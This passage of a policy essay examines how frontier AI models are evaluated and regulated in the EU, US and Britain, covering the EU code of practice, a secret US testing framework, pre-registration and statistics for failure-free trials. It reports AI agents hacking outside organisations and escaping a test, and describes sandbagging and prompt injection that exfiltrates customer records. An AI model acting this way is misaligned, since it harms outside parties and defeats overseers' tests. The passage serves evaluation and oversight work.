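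Outside evaluators have more freedom at this stage. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to its least restricted counterpart. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can therefore investigate questions that the developer did not choose and publish the answers. But testing a model does not show how millions of people use it, and the code gives evaluators no right to the records that would show this.

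Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office on a fixed schedule. They must send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days of learning that it was involved in a death.

A signatory must update the model report whenever something materially undermines its argument for safety. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their capabilities and behaviour are unchanged, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the "similarly safe" exception applies. For the AI Office, these rules largely solve the problem that NICE has with unannounced changes. However, monitoring ends when the developer retires the model, so questions that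 take a long time to answer may go unanswered, as happened with BioMarin's gene therapy.

### Early contact with the AI Office

Since August 2025, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission describes them as a preferred first step for assessing compliance and clarifying questions, and expects the office to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. The dialogues can begin well before release, perhaps during training, because developers have to notify the Commission while a model is still in development.

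They resemble scientific advice in one important respect, because the office that gives the feedback will later judge the developer. But the Commission's account mentions no briefing document, list of questions or written answer that a developer could later point to. Their main purpose is to check compliance, while EMA's advice is meant to improve a study. Only one decision-maker takes part, unlike in the EU's joint scientific consultations on medicines.

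The framework already requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached, which would make earlier advice practical. If a company expects to cross a biological tier in nine months, the AI Office has that long to discuss what evidence would show whether the company has crossed it.

### Who can read the evidence

Different decision-makers see very different parts of what a signatory produces.

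| Reader | What the code provides |
|---|---|
| AI Office | The framework and the model report, with redactions to the report only where national security law requires them; incident reports; further documents on request |
| National authorities | Incident reports, where applicable |
| Companies building on the model | Separate documentation to help them integrate the model |
| The public | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |

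The code covers documentation for companies in a separate chapter, on transparency, which the European Commission (2025) published alongside the safety chapter. The model report therefore serves a single decision-maker.

National authorities could often use a model developer's test results. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises banned practices, such as harmful manipulation, in systems that come from the model's own developer or form part of very large platforms, and national authorities supervise most others. An authority investigating whether a small company's chatbot manipulates vulnerable users would want to see how the underlying model performed in tests for manipulation. The model's developer has had to run such tests, but the code does not require it to send the authority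 the results.

Parts of the report could help an attacker, which is a good reason to give each reader only the parts they need. A company building a medical tool does not need the details of a biological weapons test. It does need to know when the model has changed materially, but the log of changes goes to the AI Office. Even the full report would not answer the bank's question about its clerks, because the chapter covers only systemic risks.

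### Enforcement by late 2026

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
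| 10 August 2026 | Rules on evaluating models and imposing fines enter into force |
| 24 August 2026 | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2025 |

Later amendments did not change when enforcement began. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations that this delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

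Under those powers, the AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, require safeguards, and have a model restricted or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the subjects included the access that developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. The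 code leaves developers much discretion in these areas, so their answers could help the AI Office decide what counts as "adequate". A request is only a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. These may be the August requests, since Virkkunen described both in similar terms.

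The incidents exposed a weakness in incident reporting and a dispute about when the law applies. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission admitted OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a large training run until they retire the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that it is unclear how the AI Office can use its powers over a model still in testing. If the sceptics are right, the office would be weakest during testing, when advice on evidence would be most useful.

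The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or had a model recalled by early December 2026, and no developer appears to have published a full model report. Staffing is one constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, and Lawfare cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

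### Whether the code is enough

The code arguably already does what an agreement on evidence would do. It names the main risks and requires developers to write down measurable thresholds, which the G-BA's order for Zolgensma left unspecified. It also gives outsiders a protected route to test models and publish what they find. Since August 2026, an authority has been able to enforce the duties the code explains with large fines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

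*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to two provisions in an earlier draft: "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators, and reports every six months on how well companies' frameworks were working. The final text refers to "adequate" access and has developers review their frameworks at least every 12 months.

The objection is that, under the code, developers largely set the criteria themselves during early planning. Ziosi, a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, and colleagues explain that this planning determines which impacts receive emphasis, how an organisation measures success and how much risk it accepts. A developer can also revise its framework later, as long as it records how and why. Nothing in the chapter expressly stops a company from raising a risk tier after an unwelcome test result, although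 the AI Office would receive the new version and could challenge it.

The second case seems stronger. The code makes developers commit to answers on subjects that others have chosen, which is very useful, but developers still choose the thresholds, comparators and most of the tests. The AI Office could narrow this gap without a new law by using its dialogues to discuss tiers and baselines before the final tests, and by asking for a question, with a date attached, about what happens after release. It would still have little reason to raise a buyer's questions, such as whether a product is worth buying, because its authority over these models comes from a law about safety and compliance.

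## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The EU's AI Office mostly reads the results of tests that developers run or commission. Government testers in the United States and Britain examine some models themselves before release, with the developer's consent. The American testers work under agreements with individual companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A month later President Trump told his agencies to design a common procedure, part of which resembles early scientific advice.

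### Executive Order 14409

The testing provisions in the White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cover only the danger that AI models could help people break into computer systems. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) of what models can do in cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework.

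Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Releasing it to these partners first is meant to give defenders a head start. For example, a power company could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals can get the model.

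The length of the window was contentious. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, and the White House withdrew it in May after the president worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones. The current 30-day window is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU code treats as a minimum for testing most risks.

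The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, is one of the agencies that build the benchmark, and its director makes the final determination after consulting other officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the determination means setting the threshold or deciding which models exceed it. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, takes it to include the decision on each model, which would mean that the NSA both helps to set the standard and applies it.

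The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or getting a new law from Congress.

### Pressure without a licence

The government influenced releases before the framework was finished. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the norm.

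Critics with quite different politics concluded that the programme was a licence in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the GPT-5.6 restrictions and an earlier case in which the administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable over security fears. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

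A company may find it hard to refuse government testing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, found no penalties for staying out, but warned that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. This gives the government leverage that a consultation on evidence would otherwise lack. But a drug company knows which body will judge its product and under which law, and EMA keeps advice separate from permission. An AI developer may find that the government testing its model is also asking it to delay the release, with no published rule for the testing or the request.

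### What developers and the public can know

The White House met its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A larger group that included Meta and Nvidia later discussed the framework with officials, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

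The White House did not publish the framework either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that only participating companies would see the details. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished.

By then a non-profit organisation had sued to obtain it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that the government first responded with 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In September the two sides reached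 an agreement, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government still declined to produce the key documents.

The White House's letter of 30 October describes the 30 records it is withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so the government was apparently clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework. The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

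A participating developer knows the procedure and can learn early whether its model is covered, but it may not know the evidence questions, because the benchmark is classified and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer that learns only that its model is above the threshold cannot tell which ability put it there, or what evidence about its safeguards would satisfy the government. In early scientific advice, by contrast, the assessors tell the company what its plan is missing.

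The case for secrecy is serious. Hostile governments could learn from a published benchmark which methods of attack American agencies consider most dangerous. Publication would also help a developer train its model for the test, perhaps even to do badly and stay below the threshold. In the October letter, the government claimed that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and explained that the names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists. Thieves might also use a public list of partners to work out where to look for an unreleased model.

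The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders could not learn the criteria, the companies covered or the partners. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer told Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

There are strong reasons to keep the test tasks secret, and probably the exact threshold too. The case is much weaker for the rules on who may become a partner, how long the government keeps its access and who receives the results. EMA keeps its advice to each company private but publishes the procedure. The White House could likewise publish the framework and put the sensitive parts in a classified annex. An official defended the decision not to publish in August by saying only that the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified, which suggests that much of the framework was not especially dangerous to disclose.

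### Two governments, one model

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has typically tested leading models before release, also on a voluntary basis. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model.

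The policy seems to have ended less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, so that developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters' account, carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), adds that representatives of Trump and the companies did not immediately comment. Both the request and the reversal are known only from press reports.

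The order of testing matters because developers will not wait long. If each government needs 30 days, testing one after the other takes 60 days instead of 30. A developer that has waited a month for the US government has a strong reason to release the model and let Britain test it afterwards, when the findings can no longer change its safeguards at launch. Parallel advice on medicines avoids this delay, because EMA and the HTA bodies start work at the same time.

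Even parallel testing would not let either government use the other's results. The reported reversal concerns what companies may share with Britain, not what American agencies may share. Axios could not establish in August whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed model sharing with foreign governments among the matters the unpublished framework left unclear.

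This should be an easier problem than in medicine. EMA and the HTA bodies were asking different questions, so a single trial sometimes needed an extra group of patients to answer both. Two security agencies want to know much the same thing about a model's ability to attack computers. One set of tests could serve them both at little extra cost, if the developer and the two governments agreed beforehand who would receive which results. Some duplication would still be worthwhile if the agencies compared their results, because a difference could expose a mistake in one set.

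### Separating the standard from the verdict

The Commerce Department's testing centre also has a role in the American framework. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

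In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, where they would report to the National Cyber Director and the head of the White House science office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, described the change as informal, citing two former officials. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Critics feared that political officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and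 money. The critics' fear is hard to confirm or dismiss while the centre does not publish its research. Independence from the developer, the main concern in the German registry, is therefore not enough when the assessor's own government has a stake in the developer's success.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu addresses the NSA's double role, arguing that an agency has nobody outside to catch its errors if it both sets a standard and verifies compliance. Liu wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work similarly when it authorises cloud computing services for its own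 use.

Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional electricity company could then see whether it qualified, and a company that the government had turned down could cite the criteria in response.

The argument for secrecy does little to weaken the first proposal, because the research centres already have secure facilities and experienced staff and could check a classified benchmark without making it public. Their contracts restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, and a laboratory may be reluctant to tell its sponsor that the sponsor's test is poor. EU law has a similar weakness, since the same Coordination Group is responsible for both advising on a medicine and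 assessing it. An extra assessor would also take up part of the 30 days, unless it checked the benchmark before the model arrived.

British experience suggests that such a check would be useful. When the AI Security Institute published its latest cyber results in December, it disclosed that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than it intended. Readers can take the error into account when they interpret the result. If the same error occurred in a classified test, the developer and other governments might never find out, and the agency that made the mistake would judge the model on the result.

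### What happens after release

Under EMA's advice or a G-BA order, much of the evidence is collected after the consultation ends. The executive order is built around one date, the release to trusted partners, and sets no questions for anyone to answer after it. The secret framework might set some, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that it does.

Other American measures come somewhat closer. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, the president's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Associated Press reports that Trump asked companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and that the administration has not explained how it will monitor this. Incident reports are valuable, but they record what went wrong and do not show whether the head start for defenders worked.

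That would make a good evidence objective. Some of the data should exist, because the order also creates a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Suppose trusted partners use a new model to find 200 serious flaws. The agreement could require them to repair at least 160 before the public release, and ask the clearinghouse to report six months later how many of the 200 flaws had been exploited by attackers. If partners repaired only 70 in time, the government would know that it needed a longer head start or better-equipped partners. The data would come from the partners, so the developer could not decide what to leave out.

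### Tests that go out of date

An obvious objection to agreeing on evidence in advance is that AI moves too fast, and Britain's cyber tests illustrate the speed. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can take them over without human help. A model first took over the institute's smaller, weakly defended network in April 2026. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, though their safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network.

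If a government and a developer had met in March to plan the evidence for a model due in December, they might reasonably have chosen the smaller network as a test, since no model had yet beaten it. By December, they would have learned almost nothing from a success there. A particular test chosen nine months ahead is likely to be too easy by the time it is used.

The question they wanted to answer would have stayed relevant much longer. Both networks help to show whether a model can take over a company's systems without human help, and differ mainly in difficulty. Even after December, part of that question remains open, because real companies often have staff or software watching for intruders. An agreement could therefore fix the question, the amount of human help, the spending limit and what counts as success. The parties could then choose the network a few weeks before the test. They could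 discuss the question once a year instead of once per model, which would also fit a 30-day window.

Replacing a test creates a problem of its own, because scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. The usual remedy is to run some earlier models on both. The numbers here are invented:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 40% | 5% |
| July model | 90% | 35% |
| December model | 100% | 70% |

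On the old test, the December model seems only slightly better than the July model, because the July model already scored 90% and no model can score above 100%. On the new test, the December model completes twice as many of the harder tasks as the July model. If both models had not taken both tests, someone might compare the December model's 70% on the new test with the July model's 90% on the old one and conclude that the danger had fallen.

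The overlap also helps convert a threshold from the old test to the new one. If the parties had agreed that a score of 50% on the old test would require stronger safeguards, the rough equivalent on the new test would be 11%. The old threshold is a fifth of the way from the March model's 40% to the July model's 90%, and 11% is a fifth of the way from 5% to 35%, their scores on the new test. Two models are a weak basis for this conversion, and a tester would want several more. But if the threshold stayed at 50%, a model could score more than four times the rough equivalent without requiring stronger safeguards.

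Some questions will also go out of date. If companies repair their software faster, a model that could have broken into a typical network in 2026 may fail against a typical network in 2028. Testers could run the model against both networks to separate changes in the model from changes in the defences. New dangers are harder to plan for, because nobody can agree on a question about a risk they have not thought of. The American benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so an agreement built on it would need a way to add other subjects.

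The objection about speed is therefore convincing when an agreement names a particular test, but much less so when it names a question. The executive order partly allows for this by telling agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, which Cooley interprets as a response to advances in frontier models. But when the tests are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a replacement is harder, easier or about something else. An independent assessor could confirm that each new test still addresses the agreed question, and the parties could record the change before anyone runs the next model on the new test.

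## Recording AI safety tests and decision rules in advance

An agreed question gives little protection if the developer can quietly change it after seeing the results. Medical researchers guard against this with pre-registration, which means recording a study's question, methods and decision rules, with a timestamp, before anyone knows the results. Readers can then compare the finished paper with the plan. AI evaluators have begun to adopt the practice, but few examples have been published so far.

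### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for treating or preventing heart and circulatory disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers had registered every trial published from 2000 onwards on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and had to name its primary outcome there. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication.

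| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Registration could have this effect because a heart trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure, and researchers who can pick the main outcome afterwards can pick one that showed a benefit. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome, but about a 22% chance of showing one on at least one of ten independent outcomes.

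The most persuasive evidence is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the one they had named. If they had been free to report that benefit as the main result, the later trials might have looked nearly as successful as the earlier ones.

The comparison between the two periods is weaker evidence. Registration and publication date coincide exactly, so the study cannot separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so tougher comparators are an unlikely explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin state that they cannot show registration caused the drop.

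Kaplan and Irvin also define registration loosely. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, so some researchers probably registered after enrolling patients. Large trials in general also often show no significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review, found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120 very large trials. Registration probably explains part of the drop that Kaplan and Irvin found, but nobody can say how much.

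### What would have changed the conclusion

AI developers have as much freedom as those early heart researchers. They can choose among many tests and versions of each test, and then decide what the scores mean. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

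One of the standard's 28 items concerns decision rules. For minimum credit, a developer must state what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion about the model. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary developer that sends its rule to the British and American government institutes before testing. Under the rule, the developer will move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks, raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points, and having its safeguards bypassed in at least 40% of testers' attempts. The other two rely on internal threat scenarios and a panel of experts.

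Suppose the model beats the experts on three benchmarks, raises novices' success by 34 points, and its safeguards fail in 41% of attempts. Under the registered rule, it moves up a tier. A developer writing the rule after seeing these results could have set the threshold for safeguard failures at 45%, which sounds just as reasonable, and kept the model in its current tier.

The standard allows a developer to change its interpretation later if it discloses the change. Read literally, the standard would give full credit even to a developer that admits it registered nothing, because McCaslin and colleagues set out to grade the reporting of tests, not the tests themselves.

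*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) was the first to score developers against the standard, using the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports specified concretely what would have changed its conclusion, so none earned even the minimum credit for that item. All three also missed six other items, including example questions and full details of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities.

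Two of the companies had part of what was needed. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the thresholds would combine. A reader could see, for example, that a model had crossed two of six thresholds, but not whether crossing three would have mattered.

Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, since nobody yet knows how much each test should count. They suggest that the company publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and remain free to revise the set. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as the company has to publish each revision with its reasons, because a set it could revise privately would be of very little use.

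These scores are a poor guide to current practice. All three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. But they had picked companies that were already among the most open.

Current reporting habits across the field would make a registered plan hard to check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. If a plan specifies one attempt per question but the report omits the number of attempts, a reader cannot tell whether the developer followed the plan.

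### A protocol for registering evaluations

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a procedure for evaluators, whereas McCaslin and colleagues offer a standard for the final report. Evaluators set goals in the first phase and choose methods in the second. In the third, they write a project plan and deposit it in a time-stamped repository before collecting any data. The next two phases cover data collection and analysis. In the sixth, evaluators draw conclusions and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

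The evaluators can publish the plan or share it only with a review board or another trusted body. Two members of the team work at the EU's AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The office could ask for plans in this form during its early dialogues with developers, which would give it the written record those dialogues seem to lack.

Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators who register their plans may still look for anything they like, as long as they label unplanned work as unplanned. This is their reply to the common objection that registration prevents exploration. The freedom to explore matters for safety because a tester who finds a dangerous ability by chance should report it, even if the plan didn't cover it.

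Their protocol is only partly suited to frontier models. They designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and they advise against using it when time is very short, as it often is before a release. It also doesn't cover in detail how to use results to decide whether to deploy a system. They point out that a 1% error rate may be acceptable in software that sorts images but catastrophic in a self-driving car. They tried the protocol on six cases, but five were existing studies and one was hypothetical, so they have not yet shown that it changes what evaluators do.

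Registration is also easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A developer can run a benchmark overnight, see the score and register a "plan" the next morning, whereas nobody can secretly run a five-year heart trial before registering it. Carro and colleagues think that outside comments on a public plan would discourage this, because reviewers may ask for changes that the secret run did not include. Registering the plan before the model exists is more reliable.

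### Registering before the model exists

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tried recording decisions in advance to limit p-hacking in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. P-hacking means running different analyses until one gives the wanted result. A researcher who uses a language model to label data can do it by rewording the instructions or adjusting the settings. They propose that the researcher fix everything in advance and then run the study on the first suitable model released afterwards, which the researcher cannot have tried.

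The team chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether 100 reviews of scientific papers were written by people or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so every "AI" label was presumably wrong. In the other, the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Calorie intake was lower on the second day in about half the pairs.

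A dishonest researcher might want to find many AI-written reviews, or to show that people ate less on the second day. The team tested 11 set-ups, some with instructions that nudged the model towards those answers. They counted a false result when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

The team registered the plan on 25 March 2026, after trying the set-ups on earlier models. xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven combinations of task and set-up had produced a false result on the last model before registration, and only one of them did so again on Grok 4.20. The team then ran the same plan on five later models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Across all 20 models, old and new, false results did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

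The six-out-of-seven result comes from a tiny sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. The threshold for a false result was also low. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. About 69% of its false results would therefore disappear on the next try by chance, which is close to the 73% that the team observed. The study shows that a set-up that produces a false result by luck seldom does so again, but it provides less evidence about a trick that works reliably on every model.

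The results for Grok 4.20 support registration more strongly. Of the 22 combinations of task and set-up, five gave a false result on that model, and four of these were new. A researcher who waited for the new model without registering a plan could have tried all 22 and published one of the five. The protection therefore came mostly from having to commit to a set-up, and only partly from the change of model.

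The study also shows that people can set a question for a model nobody has seen, if they define which models count. Thomas and colleagues included only general-purpose conversational models from four companies, available through one named service, and excluded small and special-purpose versions. They advise making the rule precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. A safety agreement would need a similar rule, or a developer could avoid the test by calling its next model a "preview".

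Their rule of discarding a model's results if more than half its answers were unusable makes sense for labelling data but would be dangerous in a safety agreement. A developer could escape a safety test if its model gave garbled answers, so the agreement should treat unusable answers as missing evidence that the developer must still provide.

The greater difficulty is that Thomas and colleagues were outsiders. They could not use the next model before its release, and the companies had no stake in how it labelled food diaries. A developer, however, works with unfinished versions of its model for months and very much wants it to pass. For a safety test, the parties would therefore have to register the plan before the developer tests any version of the model, and someone other than the developer should choose the final test items.

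Registering early need not slow anyone down. Someone who registered a plan on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model.

### How many clean trials are enough

A decision rule also has to specify how much testing it requires. Suppose an AI assistant handles letters, and testers hide instructions in some of them to trick it into sending a customer's records to a stranger. If it refuses every time, how confident the testers can be still depends on how many times they tried.

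If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of bound to a 1983 medical statistics paper and gives 299 as the number of failure-free trials needed to bound the failure rate at 1%.

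| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Suppose two organisations want to use the assistant. At a bank, a clerk approves every message before it goes out, so the bank can tolerate a failure rate of 1%. A hospital wants the assistant to send messages by itself and will accept no more than 0.1%. If the assistant completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%. That is enough evidence for the bank, but the hospital still doesn't know whether the rate is below 0.1%.

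A run of 3,000 trials without a failure would satisfy both decision-makers. When decision-makers differ only in how much risk they accept, one test can serve them all if it is large enough for the strictest. The developer only needs to know the strictest limit before it starts. In medicine, by contrast, a regulator and a payer may want different comparators, and a larger trial of the same design would not resolve that.

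Requiring zero failures can also mean rejecting a good system. If the true failure rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the hospital's limit, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials is still 45%. One failure raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, which is within the bank's limit but above the hospital's. The hospital could instead plan for about 4,750 trials and allow one failure, which gives the same 0.1% bound.

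The developer has to decide how many test runs to make before testing begins. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing a run of 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer can make up to ten runs and report only the best, the chance rises to about 40%. The report would look the same in both cases, so the plan should state the number of runs and require the developer to report every one.

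Showing that a model gives dangerous help less than once in a million requests would take about three million trials without a failure, which is impractical. Kaur suggests looking for a more revealing test. Suppose a skilled team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team cannot break a model, the odds that it is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a fixed list could need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence, if the dangerous model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often. However, nobody knows such success rates for a real team, so the parties would first have to try the team on models whose weaknesses they already know.

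### When real use differs from the test

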